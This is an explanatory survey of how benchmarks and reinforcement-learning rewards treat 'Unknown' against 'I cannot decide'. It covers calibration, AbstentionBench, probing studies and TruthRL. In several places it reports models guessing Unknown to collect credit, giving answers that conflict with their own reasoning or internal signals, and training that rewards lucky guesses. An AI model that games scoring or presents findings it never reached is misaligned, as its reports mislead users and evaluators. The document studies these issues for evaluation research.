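Claude's results look poor on either reading, but only the first shows that its Unknown answers gave a reader almost no information about the item. They were correct 36.4% of the time, and 33.8% of all items were unsettled. Claude answered Unknown on 81% of unsettled items and 73% of settled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's Unknown answers were correct 52.1% of the time.

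A penalty of 1 point for wrong answers widens the disagreement between the readings. The totals are for all 204 items.

| Rule for Unknown | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Always Unknown | Flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 56 | −32 | −66 | 204 |
| Abstention: always 0 | 51 | 10 | 0 | 135 |
| Exempt: +1 if right, 0 if wrong | 112 | 66 | 69 | 204 |

Under the exemption, a program that prints Unknown without reading the item scores higher than Claude. When Unknown counts as a verdict, Claude scores well above that program but still below zero, so it would have scored higher by answering "I cannot decide" to every item, had the prompt allowed it.

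Reading Unknown as abstention can also make a mixed result look like a pure improvement. With the negation procedure, Claude's coverage rose from 24.5% to 41.2% and its answered accuracy from 60.0% to 61.9%, but the model lost eight correct Unknown verdicts. Huang and colleagues report that loss in separate figures for the unsettled items.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and the prompt barred written reasoning, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The same arithmetic would still separate the two readings for any set of answers.

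### Calibration of the Unknown label

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual summary figure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. In a three-way task, the confidence for each answer should be the probability the model assigns to the label it chose, including when that label is Unknown.

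Leaving out the Unknown answers can hide most of the error. Suppose a model answers 100 items, each with 90% confidence. It answers True or False on 50 and gets 45 right, and it answers Unknown on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

| Answers included | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and False only | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Unknown only | 90% | 50% | 0.40 |
| All | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |

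A tester who treats Unknown as an abstention will report that the model is perfectly calibrated. Pooling all the answers reveals the miscalibration but understates it, and in other cases overconfidence on one label could cancel underconfidence on another. Measuring calibration separately for each label avoids both problems.

Huang and colleagues collected no confidence figures, so nobody can calculate a calibration error from their results. Based on their counts, a calibrated GPT-5.2 would have averaged about 79% confidence when it answered True or False and about 52% when it answered Unknown.

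Mohammad and Hasan calculated calibration error only on items that their rule labelled True or False. The error was 0.089 for Qwen2.5-3B, based on 15 items, and 0.187 for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the main text of their paper, they call the lower error the one genuine improvement that came with size, but in an appendix they call it an artefact of aggressive filtering, which is the more convincing explanation.

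A model could also shrink its calibration error by answering less. If an Uncertain item adds nothing to the error but still counts in the total, the error over all items falls in proportion to coverage. For Qwen2.5-3B, it would be 0.089 × 0.074, or less than 0.01. Mohammad and Hasan present this as a failure of the standard measure to account for abstention. But it happens only if the tester assigns no confidence score to the Uncertain outputs, and one can be calculated from the paper's data.

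Consistent premises cannot entail both H and not-H, so the probability that a model's two answers imply for Unknown is 1 − p(H) − p(¬H), or zero where p(H) and p(¬H) add up to more than 1. This is about 0.91 for Qwen2.5-3B, based on the published averages. The authors counted only 30% of the items as unsettled, so the model was overconfident in Unknown by about 60 percentage points, an error that the figure of 0.089 does not include.

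The same calculation gives Phi-2 an average of only 0.03 for Unknown, yet the rule labelled 58% of its outputs Uncertain. Phi-2's two probabilities never summed to less than 0.61, so it never gave a firm "no" to both questions. Its Uncertain labels came from weak, closely matched or contradictory answers. It is reasonable to treat those answers as abstentions, unlike Qwen2.5-3B's firm "no" to both questions.

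### Risk and coverage

A *risk–coverage curve* shows how a model's error rate changes as it answers more items. The tester ranks the items by the model's confidence, then scores the most confident tenth, the most confident fifth, and so on up to the full set. A good curve starts near zero and rises slowly, which means that the model's confidence is a good guide to which of its answers are correct.

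If Unknown is a verdict, a confident Unknown keeps its place in this ranking, and the flawless model makes no errors at any coverage. If Unknown is an abstention, the flawless model's curve stops at 66.2% coverage on Huang's set. Beyond that, it would have to answer True or False on unsettled items, where both are wrong, and its error rate would reach 33.8% at full coverage. GPT-5.2's answers likewise give a point at 100% coverage with 36.3% errors if Unknown is a verdict, or at 42.6% coverage with 20.7% errors if it is an abstention. These points lie on different curves, so comparing a model plotted one way with a model plotted the other way is meaningless.

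Mohammad and Hasan varied the probability a model needed before their rule would label an item True or False. Phi-2 appeared to show the usual tradeoff between coverage and accuracy, with 58.3% coverage and 48.7% answered accuracy at the loosest setting, and 13.7% and 75.0% at the strictest. TinyLlama's coverage at the loosest setting was 86.7%, or 177 items, but by their count the correct answer was True or False for only 142. Because coverage exceeded that number, at least 35 of TinyLlama's answers had to be on items whose correct answer was Unknown, however well it reasoned about the others.

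Whether Unknown counts as an answer or a rejection matters even more when coverage is a target. Charoenphakdee and colleagues describe an approach in which the designer sets a minimum accuracy for the answered items and maximizes coverage, instead of fixing a penalty for rejection. Suppose the minimum is 80% and the tester counts Unknown as a rejection. The flawless model gets all 135 settled items right at 66.2% coverage. It can raise its coverage to 82.4% by giving wrong answers, True or False, on 33 items it has correctly identified as unsettled, because 135 correct answers out of 168 is still just over 80%.

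### Rewarding "I don't know"

The best-known argument about scoring and abstention is that language models make up plausible falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this scoring, some answer always has a chance of earning the point and abstaining has none, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

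They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. The threshold is the one derived above. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, tests this idea on SimpleQA with four models. As a simple remedy for made-up answers, each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved all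 four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so "I don't know" can only be an abstention. The formal argument defines a set of abstaining responses and grades each of them 0. "Unknown" in FOLIO is a substantive answer outside that set, since it earns full credit on 69 of the 204 items. The abstaining response there would be "I cannot decide".

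With the terms matched this way, the argument also applies to three-way benchmarks. Accuracy gives no credit for "I cannot decide", so a model maximizes its expected score by always choosing the likeliest label. Suppose its probabilities for True, False and Unknown are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. The best choice is Unknown, even though the model's own probabilities give that answer a 55% chance of being wrong. The answer is a guess about the premises, just as an invented birthday is a guess about a person, even though "Unknown" sounds modest.

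Treating Unknown as "I don't know" leads to two mistakes. The first is to think that FOLIO already rewards admissions of ignorance and so avoids the problem. FOLIO gives credit for the word "Unknown" on a third of its items, whatever the model's reason for giving it. The second is to score correct verdicts as abstentions. In one form of their scoring rule, Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining. If every Unknown in Huang's set counted as an abstention, the flawless model would average 0.92 instead of 1, because it would lose a quarter of a point each time it correctly found that the premises leave a conclusion open.

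The remedy that compares two answers must also separate the verdict Unknown from an abstention. If the model answers Unknown both times, the answers agree and Unknown should stand. If it answers True once and Unknown once, the program should return "I cannot decide". Returning Unknown for every disagreement would earn points by luck on items whose correct answer is Unknown, making the remedy look better than it is.

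For a three-way item, the instruction could say that a correct True, False or Unknown earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I cannot decide" earns 0, so the model should choose one of the three labels only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Repeating the test with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 would show how the model uses each answer. Kalai and colleagues call a model *behaviourally calibrated* if it abstains exactly when its chance of being right falls below the stated threshold. As the penalty rises, such a model should replace doubtful answers of all three kinds with "I cannot decide", and its remaining Unknown verdicts should be right more often. A model that gives Unknown more often as the penalty rises is using it to abstain, despite the instruction.

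The 2026 paper acknowledges that a test with explicit penalties measures how well a model follows a stated threshold, not how it chooses one for itself. This is a drawback because people who use a language model rarely say how confident it should be before it answers.

### What a report should include

Covering both readings of "Unknown" takes a table of counts, because no single score can serve both. Here are GPT-5.2's results as counts.

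| Correct label | Correct True or False | Wrong True or False | Unknown | "I cannot decide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled (135 items) | 69 | 10 | 56 | not offered |
| Unsettled (69 items) | – | 8 | 61 | not offered |

A reader can use these counts to work out every figure in the comparison of the two readings, along with the rates of false and missed Unknowns. A full confusion matrix would also give True and False separate rows and columns. This would show, for example, whether a model that misses an Unknown answers True more often than False, as Claude did by nine to four. Huang and colleagues include such matrices in an appendix.

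The last column gives the abstention rate, which should be kept separate from Unknown, with one figure for settled items and another for unsettled ones. If the prompt offered no way to abstain, the entry should be "not offered", as here, because a zero would suggest that the model could always decide. A study that also collects confidence figures should report calibration for each of the three labels, with the number of answers used to calculate each figure.

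## What counts as abstaining, and what it shows about honesty

"The premises do not settle it" is a claim about the premises, while "I cannot tell" is a report about the speaker. For example, "Maria is trained in CPR" follows from the rule about nurses on the ward, so "The premises do not settle it" is false whoever says it. "I cannot tell" is true from a model that has failed to apply the rule to Maria and false from one that has applied it. A tester can check the claim about the premises using the premises alone, but needs evidence about the model to check "I cannot tell".

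### Honest and dishonest Unknowns

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model takes to be true, such as the conclusion it reached in its reasoning. An answer can be dishonest in this sense without any intent to deceive. The table covers three states a model could be in when it answers Unknown to a prompt that defines Unknown as a verdict.

| What the model takes to be so | Is "Unknown" honest? | Mark on a settled item | Mark on an unsettled item |
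|---|---|---|---|
| The premises leave the conclusion open | Yes | Wrong | Correct |
| Nothing, because it could not decide | No | Wrong | Correct |
| The conclusion is True | No | Wrong | Correct |

A model that overlooks the rule and answers Unknown to "Maria is trained in CPR" is in the first state, and its answer is sincere but wrong.

When a model answers "Unknown" because it failed to reach a verdict, the answer presents a finding the model never made, even if it matches the label. How much this matters depends on the options in the prompt. If they are only True, False and Unknown, a reader should treat the answer as a best guess, like a pupil's answer in a multiple-choice exam. If they also include "I cannot decide", the model could have given an accurate answer and did not.

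In the third state, the model concludes in its reasoning that Maria is trained but then answers Unknown. That answer is marked wrong, but the same kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer can also receive credit. For example, a model might wrongly reason that Tom must be a nurse because he is trained in CPR, and then answer Unknown. It would get full credit because the label is Unknown.

Researchers can't use accuracy on unsettled items to detect any of the three, or accuracy on settled items to tell them apart. That requires other evidence, such as an explicit option to abstain, the model's written reasoning, or its internal states.

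### What AbstentionBench counts

Tests of abstention often treat the two statements as one. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025), tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Most of the datasets already existed, but the researchers made three by taking problems from maths and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by declining everything. Its main score, *recall*, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

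They define an abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering the question. Their examples include "expressing a lack of knowledge", which is a report about the model, and "highlighting unanswerable aspects of the prompt", which is a claim about the question. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. One example in its instructions is a question about whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. The reply "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention in that example, although it expresses no doubt.

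The benchmark sorts its questions into six scenarios. The examples below come from the paper, in shortened form.

| Scenario | Example | What a good reply would convey | What the reply is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | The text does not say | The question |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | It depends which team "we" means | The question |
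| False premise | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | He did not write it | The question |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | It depends on the criteria | The question |
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has decided yet | What anyone knows |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of a recent TV season? | The model's information may be out of date | The model |

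The stale scenario is the only one that, as a whole, calls for a report about the model. A few questions in other scenarios do too. For example, the benchmark classifies a request to translate an audio file as "answer unknown", although the obstacle is that the model cannot process audio. The underspecified context scenario is the closest to a three-way logic benchmark. The right answer to the question about Betty and James is "The text does not say", which is an Unknown verdict.

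Each question has one label for whether a model should abstain, and that label is the same for all 20 models, even when the question is stale. To label stale questions, the researchers compared two dated versions of a set of questions about current affairs and marked a question unanswerable if its answer had changed between them. They chose the dates to fit the latest training cut-off of any model in the study.

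The labels therefore don't depend on what a particular model can work out. If a model says "I don't know" to an answerable chemistry question that it would have got wrong, it has reported its limits accurately, but the benchmark counts the reply as an unnecessary abstention. A model that reported its limits perfectly but was weak at chemistry would do badly on this measure.

### The drop after reasoning training

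The paper's best-known result is that abstention falls by 24% on average after reasoning training, which teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The figure comes from two pairs of models, each with an instruction-tuned model and a version trained further in reasoning.

| Pair | Recall before | Recall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
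| Qwen2.5 32B, s1.1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The falls are 20 and 28 percentage points, so the "24%" is their average in percentage points. Relative to the models' starting levels, the falls are 30% and 39%. Both models became slightly more accurate on answerable questions. Model size made much less difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

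Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of open models, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Each model starts as a base model that only predicts text. It learns first from example answers, then from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Stage | 8B recall | 8B accuracy | 70B recall | 70B accuracy |
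|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Example answers | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preferred answers | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Checkable tasks | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The last stage reduces abstention by one or two points, far less than the 20 and 28 points in the two pairs. The researchers stress this drop and suggest that rewarding clear-cut answers makes models worse at handling questions without one. The averages don't show that the 8B model's abstention fell on underspecified contexts. Most of that fall happened when the model learned from example answers. Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have raised its scores elsewhere.

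The 24-point drop shows that two reasoning models more often gave direct answers to questions that had no direct answer. That matters to anyone who relies on the answers. But most of the questions test whether a model detects a flaw in the question, and a model may detect the flaw and answer anyway, so the drop is not evidence that the models have less self-knowledge.

One of the paper's transcripts shows this. The question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, with four speeds as options. The other facts needed to answer it were in the deleted text. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that the problem does not give the ladder's length. It then tried 5 metres because textbook problems often use that length, tried other lengths, and considered working backwards from the options. Its final answer was the second option, 6√2.

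The test procedure pushed the model in that direction. None of the four options was "cannot be determined". The researchers also cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted "Final Answer:" for s1.1 to continue from. The DeepSeek model got a similar cue. The instruction-tuned models did not, so the cue may explain some of the drop.

When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more abstentions, but also more on answerable questions. Doubt in a chain of thought is therefore an unreliable sign that the model has recognised a flaw in the question. A model trained to check itself may write "wait, is something missing?" about an answerable problem.

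The judge adds further uncertainty. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the 300 human-labelled responses, half of them reserved for the final test, all came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. None came from a reasoning model or from the maths and science datasets. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the model should abstain, which could bias its decisions.

A system prompt that described when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more often. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But if an instruction is enough to make a model abstain, the model could already recognise at least some of the flaws in the questions and had been answering anyway.

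*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), a later paper, points in the same direction. It compares six pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned version. The reasoning models tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned versions did better on the unanswerable ones, mainly because of four of the pairs.

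*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests six models that interpret images and instructions for robots, using 6,069 image-instruction pairs. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that was not in the image, but 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less.

More reasoning does not always have this effect. On the science questions in AbstentionBench, OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

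### One category or two

Pooling the two kinds of response has a good practical reason behind it. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a vet has prescribed a drug at 5 mg per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without stating its weight. "I don't know" and "it depends on her weight" both keep the owner from giving a dose that the model made up. Either response is enough if the aim is to prevent unsupported answers, and judging is easier when the two don't have to be separated.

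But an owner who hears "it depends on her weight" can weigh the dog and ask again, while one who hears "I don't know" may go to someone else, who will ask for the weight.

The difference is greater when the question has an answer. If the owner had said the dog weighs 20 kg, the dose would be 100 mg. "I don't know" would then be unhelpful but possibly true, while "you haven't told me her weight" would be false. A claim that information is missing needs support like any other answer. Pooling the two responses is therefore defensible on unanswerable questions, but on answerable ones it groups a false statement with an honest admission.

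Some prompts merge the verdict and the abstention before the model answers. The AbstentionBench system prompt tells the model to respond "I don't know" when there is too little evidence for an answer, so the model has to express a finding about the question as a report about itself. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, 3,678 of them unanswerable, to evaluate a model trained to write "I don't know". It acknowledges that the benchmark has only two classes and that the model also treats unanswerable questions as a reason to abstain.

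*TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of physics questions about videos, counts an even wider range of answers as abstentions. Its judge accepts "cannot be determined", "I don't know" and, on a question with two options, "neither". But if a question offers only left or right, "neither" could be a confident answer that the ball went straight on.

*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. This benchmark of advanced mathematics includes 99 "refusal" questions, all taken from problems the organisers had rejected for contradicting themselves, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer. A model passes by giving a *diagnostic refusal*, which states that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It fails if it gives a specific answer or if it declines "without engaging the mathematical validity of the prompt", for example by saying only "I don't know".

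Each model had three attempts at every question. The scores below come from models that newer ones have largely replaced.

| Model | Average over three attempts | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 2.7% | 5.1% |

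The gap between the columns is large for GLM-5, which pointed out flaws in many problems on one attempt but answered the same problems on another. A single answer is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot detect the flaw.

More computation helped GPT-OSS-120B with ordinary problems but not with refusal questions. With higher reasoning effort and a longer limit, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, while the same measure on refusal questions fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

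The main text requires a model to diagnose the flaw, but the appendix loosens this rule by describing an explanation as ideal, not compulsory. Every question in the set is defective, so a program could score highly by calling every problem ill-posed without reading any of them. The benchmark's 340 hard problems would expose such a program, because they all have answers.

Son and colleagues distinguish a verdict from an abstention but give credit only for the verdict. This scoring suits a test of whether models recognise flawed problems, but it does not measure honesty, because an admission of being unable to decide gets the same zero as an invented proof. Measuring both would require separate marks for finding the flaw, reporting an inability to decide, and giving an unsupported answer.

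Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, come closer by reporting both how often a model wrote "I don't know" on unanswerable maths problems and how often its reason was right. They told five open reasoning models to write the phrase if a problem lacked information or was unsolvable, and then to give the reason. Qwen3-14B wrote it on 54.2% of the unanswerable problems in one dataset and gave the right reason on 48.2%.

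Across the five models and two datasets, the second figure was 85% to 93% of the first, so "I don't know" usually accompanied a correct verdict about the problem. As with the models that gave the item as the reason for their Unknown answers, the wording of a response does not show whether it is a verdict on the problem or an abstention. The reasons are better evidence here because the researchers checked them against the flaw in each problem.

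### Stopping a model halfway

The title of that paper makes a claim about honesty, that models answer unanswerable questions while knowing better. Liu and colleagues tested five models on problems made unanswerable by, for example, deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. They divided the failures into *hallucinated answers*, in which the model invents the missing facts, and *cognitive fixation*, in which it is still reasoning when it reaches its 10,000-token limit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only Llama-based model, abstained correctly on 16.9% of the problems in one test set, hallucinated an answer on 27.8% and ran out of tokens on 55.3%.

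In the last group, the model gave no answer, so it did not knowingly give a wrong one. To see what the models had noticed, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. The share was lower for hallucinated answers. When the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, many gave the right explanation.

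That second request reveals that the problem is unanswerable, which the model is supposed to work out for itself. Ling and colleagues' second attempt had the same weakness, since their message revealed that an answer existed. Repeated interruptions also give a model several chances to write "I don't know", and it sometimes does so on answerable problems. When the researchers made the Llama-based model abstain after any such reply, its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 61.9% to 58.1%.

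### Signals inside the model

A model's internal states offer evidence that does not depend on a leading question. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those states, such as whether a problem is solvable. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end. But by then the model may have written that a fact is missing, and the probe may be detecting the effect of those words.

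Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes on each of seven open models, using 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable. The "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model's response treated it as solvable, as judged by another language model. The judge counted a failed attempt as treating the problem as solvable, which distinguished giving up from concluding that no solution exists.

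The researchers measured the probes by AUC, roughly the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. The knowledge probe scored between 0.66 and 0.87 depending on the model, and the verbalization probe scored between 0.83 and 0.94. The two probes relied on partly different patterns in the models' internal states.

Xiros and colleagues then changed the standard prompt, which only asked the model to solve the problem, to one that also allowed the answer "unsolvable". On unsolvable problems, this change reversed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 34.6% of cases for Gemma-4-31B, and only the knowledge probe's in 6.6%. Most of the other models showed a similar difference. The researchers conclude that prompts mainly change what a model says about solvability and have little effect on what it knows.

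The design favours that result because the researchers trained both probes on responses to all the prompts together. For the knowledge probe, an unsolvable problem has the same label under every prompt, so that probe learns to ignore the prompt. The verbalization probe's label changes whenever the response does, so that probe learns to follow the prompt's effect. The knowledge probe would therefore probably be more stable even if the model had no settled view of its own.

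The same problem affects the finding that abstentions and made-up answers differ more on the verbalization probe. That probe is trained to separate the two groups, whereas the knowledge probe is trained with both labeled as unsolvable.

In one of the paper's examples, a problem asks for licence plates with two different letters, then adds that the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the contradiction and answered 1170. The knowledge probe's score was 0.72 in favour of "unsolvable", which the researchers present as the model recognising the flaw internally. If the score is an ordinary log-odds, it corresponds to a probability of about 67%. But 81% of the probe's training data came from unsolvable problems, so unless the researchers corrected for that imbalance, the probe rated this problem as less likely to be unsolvable than the average problem in its training data.

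Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated the problems into French and Greek and measured how often the solvability probe agreed with the verdict in the response, which they call "faithfulness". Faithfulness was slightly higher in Greek than in English for Gemma (62.6% against 61.2%) and the two Qwen models. When the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, faithfulness on unsolvable problems rose in every model (from 27.1% to 76.2% for Gemma in English).

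This measure largely reflects correct abstention. The probe was trained to predict the true label, so with a perfect probe, agreement on unsolvable problems would equal the share of responses that label the problem unsolvable. Gemma's rise therefore shows mainly that it outputs "unsolvable" more often when the prompt allows it. The standard prompt asks for a solution and a final answer, so a model that gives an answer may be following the instruction.

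A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this, Xiros and colleagues pushed the models' internal states along the directions the probes had found, a method called *steering*. In Qwen3-4B, strong steering raised abstention on solvable problems from 1% to as much as 60–80%. Steering only where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem avoided most of this increase and still raised abstention on unsolvable problems. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probe readings but had no measurable effect on how often the models abstained.

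This is some evidence that the signal influences the Qwen models' output. The researchers accept that the two directions do not drive abstention in Gemma and Llama, so it is hard to describe the signal as knowledge that those models withhold.

Checking whether a model's "I cannot tell" matches its internal state would require a different probe. All three studies trained their solvability probes on whether a problem has a solution, so a hard but solvable problem gets the same label whether or not the model can solve it. Researchers would instead have to train a probe on whether that model can solve each problem, then compare the probe's predictions with what the model says about itself.

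## Training a model to say "cannot be determined" and "I cannot decide"

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The experiments below use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or twelve. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

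### What a correctness reward teaches

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for the correct label and 0 for anything else. On "Tom is a nurse on the ward", the model works out the two situations, answers Unknown and gets the point. On another undetermined item, which has fifteen linked rules, it loses track of the reasoning, answers Unknown by default and also gets the point. GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning before the label, so it trains the model both to check the two situations and to answer Unknown when it loses track.

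Training on items labelled True or False discourages the model from giving up and answering Unknown, while training on items labelled Unknown encourages it. Suppose the model gets stuck on two long items, one labelled Unknown and one labelled True, and on each it answers Unknown five times out of eight and True the other three.

| Correct label | Group average | Unknown, relative to the average | True, relative to the average |
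|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| True | 0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 |

The model could not decide either item, so a reward for abstention would treat the two alike. The correctness reward pushes the model to find what distinguishes the two sets of premises, which it needs to reach a verdict.

If the model finds no such difference, the reward favours the most common label among the items it cannot decide. Let q be the share of those items that are unsettled, and suppose the rest divide equally between True and False. Unknown then earns q on average and a guess of True earns (1 − q)/2, so Unknown earns more if q is above 1/3. If half of these items are unsettled, the model will learn to write Unknown whenever it cannot decide. If only a fifth are, it will learn to guess True or False.

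When training rewards only correctness, an explicit "I cannot decide" always scores 0. This is below the average of any group that contains a correct answer, and training never reinforces it in any group. Such training therefore teaches the model to give verdicts and tends to eliminate abstention.

### Rewarding a verdict only with its proof

A grader can avoid rewarding lucky guesses of Unknown by requiring evidence. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on items in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. The model must call a goal DERIVABLE and prove it, or call it UNDERIVABLE and list everything that follows from the facts and rules. A program checks the proof or the list. Because the rules contain no negation, they can never refute a goal, so UNDERIVABLE amounts to an Unknown verdict.

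In some runs, either verdict earned 1 point with valid evidence and nothing without it, so a model that was stuck and just wrote UNDERIVABLE got no reward. Throughout this training, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 90% to 99.5% of underivable goals. The share of its lists that passed the check rose from 77% to 86% on the easier items and from 66% to 77% on the harder ones. A complete list is short because the items involve only 20 possible facts. For a FOLIO story, the evidence could instead be a pair of situations.

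In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) also trained models on items with an Unknown label. Their GraphLA items state the price of one dish and relate the prices of others by a chain of equations. The model must work out the price of a dish at the end of the chain. Half of the items lack one necessary equation, so the correct answer is "Unknown". This answer is a verdict about the equations, although the researchers call it honest abstention. They distinguish recognising one's own limits from recognising that a question has no answer in the given information, and say that their datasets test the second.

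The small models in this study were nearly always wrong on long chains, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group is wrong. The researchers' method, ANCHOR, therefore adds a correct worked answer to every group. For an item with a missing equation, the worked answer follows every available link before concluding "Unknown", so the model has an exhaustive search to imitate. The researchers report that ANCHOR prevented training from collapsing and improved results on both kinds of item.

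Their second dataset, GraphLI, tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion is derivable from logical implications. Some of its "No" items come from negating a conclusion that the premises entail, and others from removing a premise. "No" therefore covers both refuted and undetermined conclusions, so training on GraphLI cannot teach a model to tell False from Unknown.

### Making "I don't know" worth more than a wrong answer

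*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on factual questions with a three-valued reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this reward with a two-valued one that also gave −1 for abstentions.

When a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", the two-valued reward scores them all −1 and the model learns nothing. The three-valued reward scores the abstentions above the group's average, so they become more likely. If the rest of the group is correct instead, the abstentions score below average and become less likely. The three-valued reward can therefore encourage or discourage abstention depending on whether the model can answer the question, which a correctness reward cannot do.

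Wei and colleagues also tried making the abstention reward negative or positive. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The last column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | – |
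| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 50% |
| Abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 75% |

The abstention rate rises with the threshold, as the theory predicts. The abstentions are also selective. Compared with the two-valued reward, the neutral setting reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. A model that abstained at random on 24% of the questions would have lost about 14 points of correct answers.

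When the prompt includes documents, "I don't know" may sometimes mean that the documents lack the answer, and the reward is the same for that verdict as for an abstention.

Other ways of training a model to abstain can teach it to say "I don't know" without teaching it to judge when it doesn't know. R-Tuning, which Wei and colleagues compared with their method, TruthRL, finds the questions that a model gets wrong in all of 256 attempts, then trains it to imitate "I don't know" responses to them. After this training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of grade-school maths problems, although it had solved 83% of them before. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

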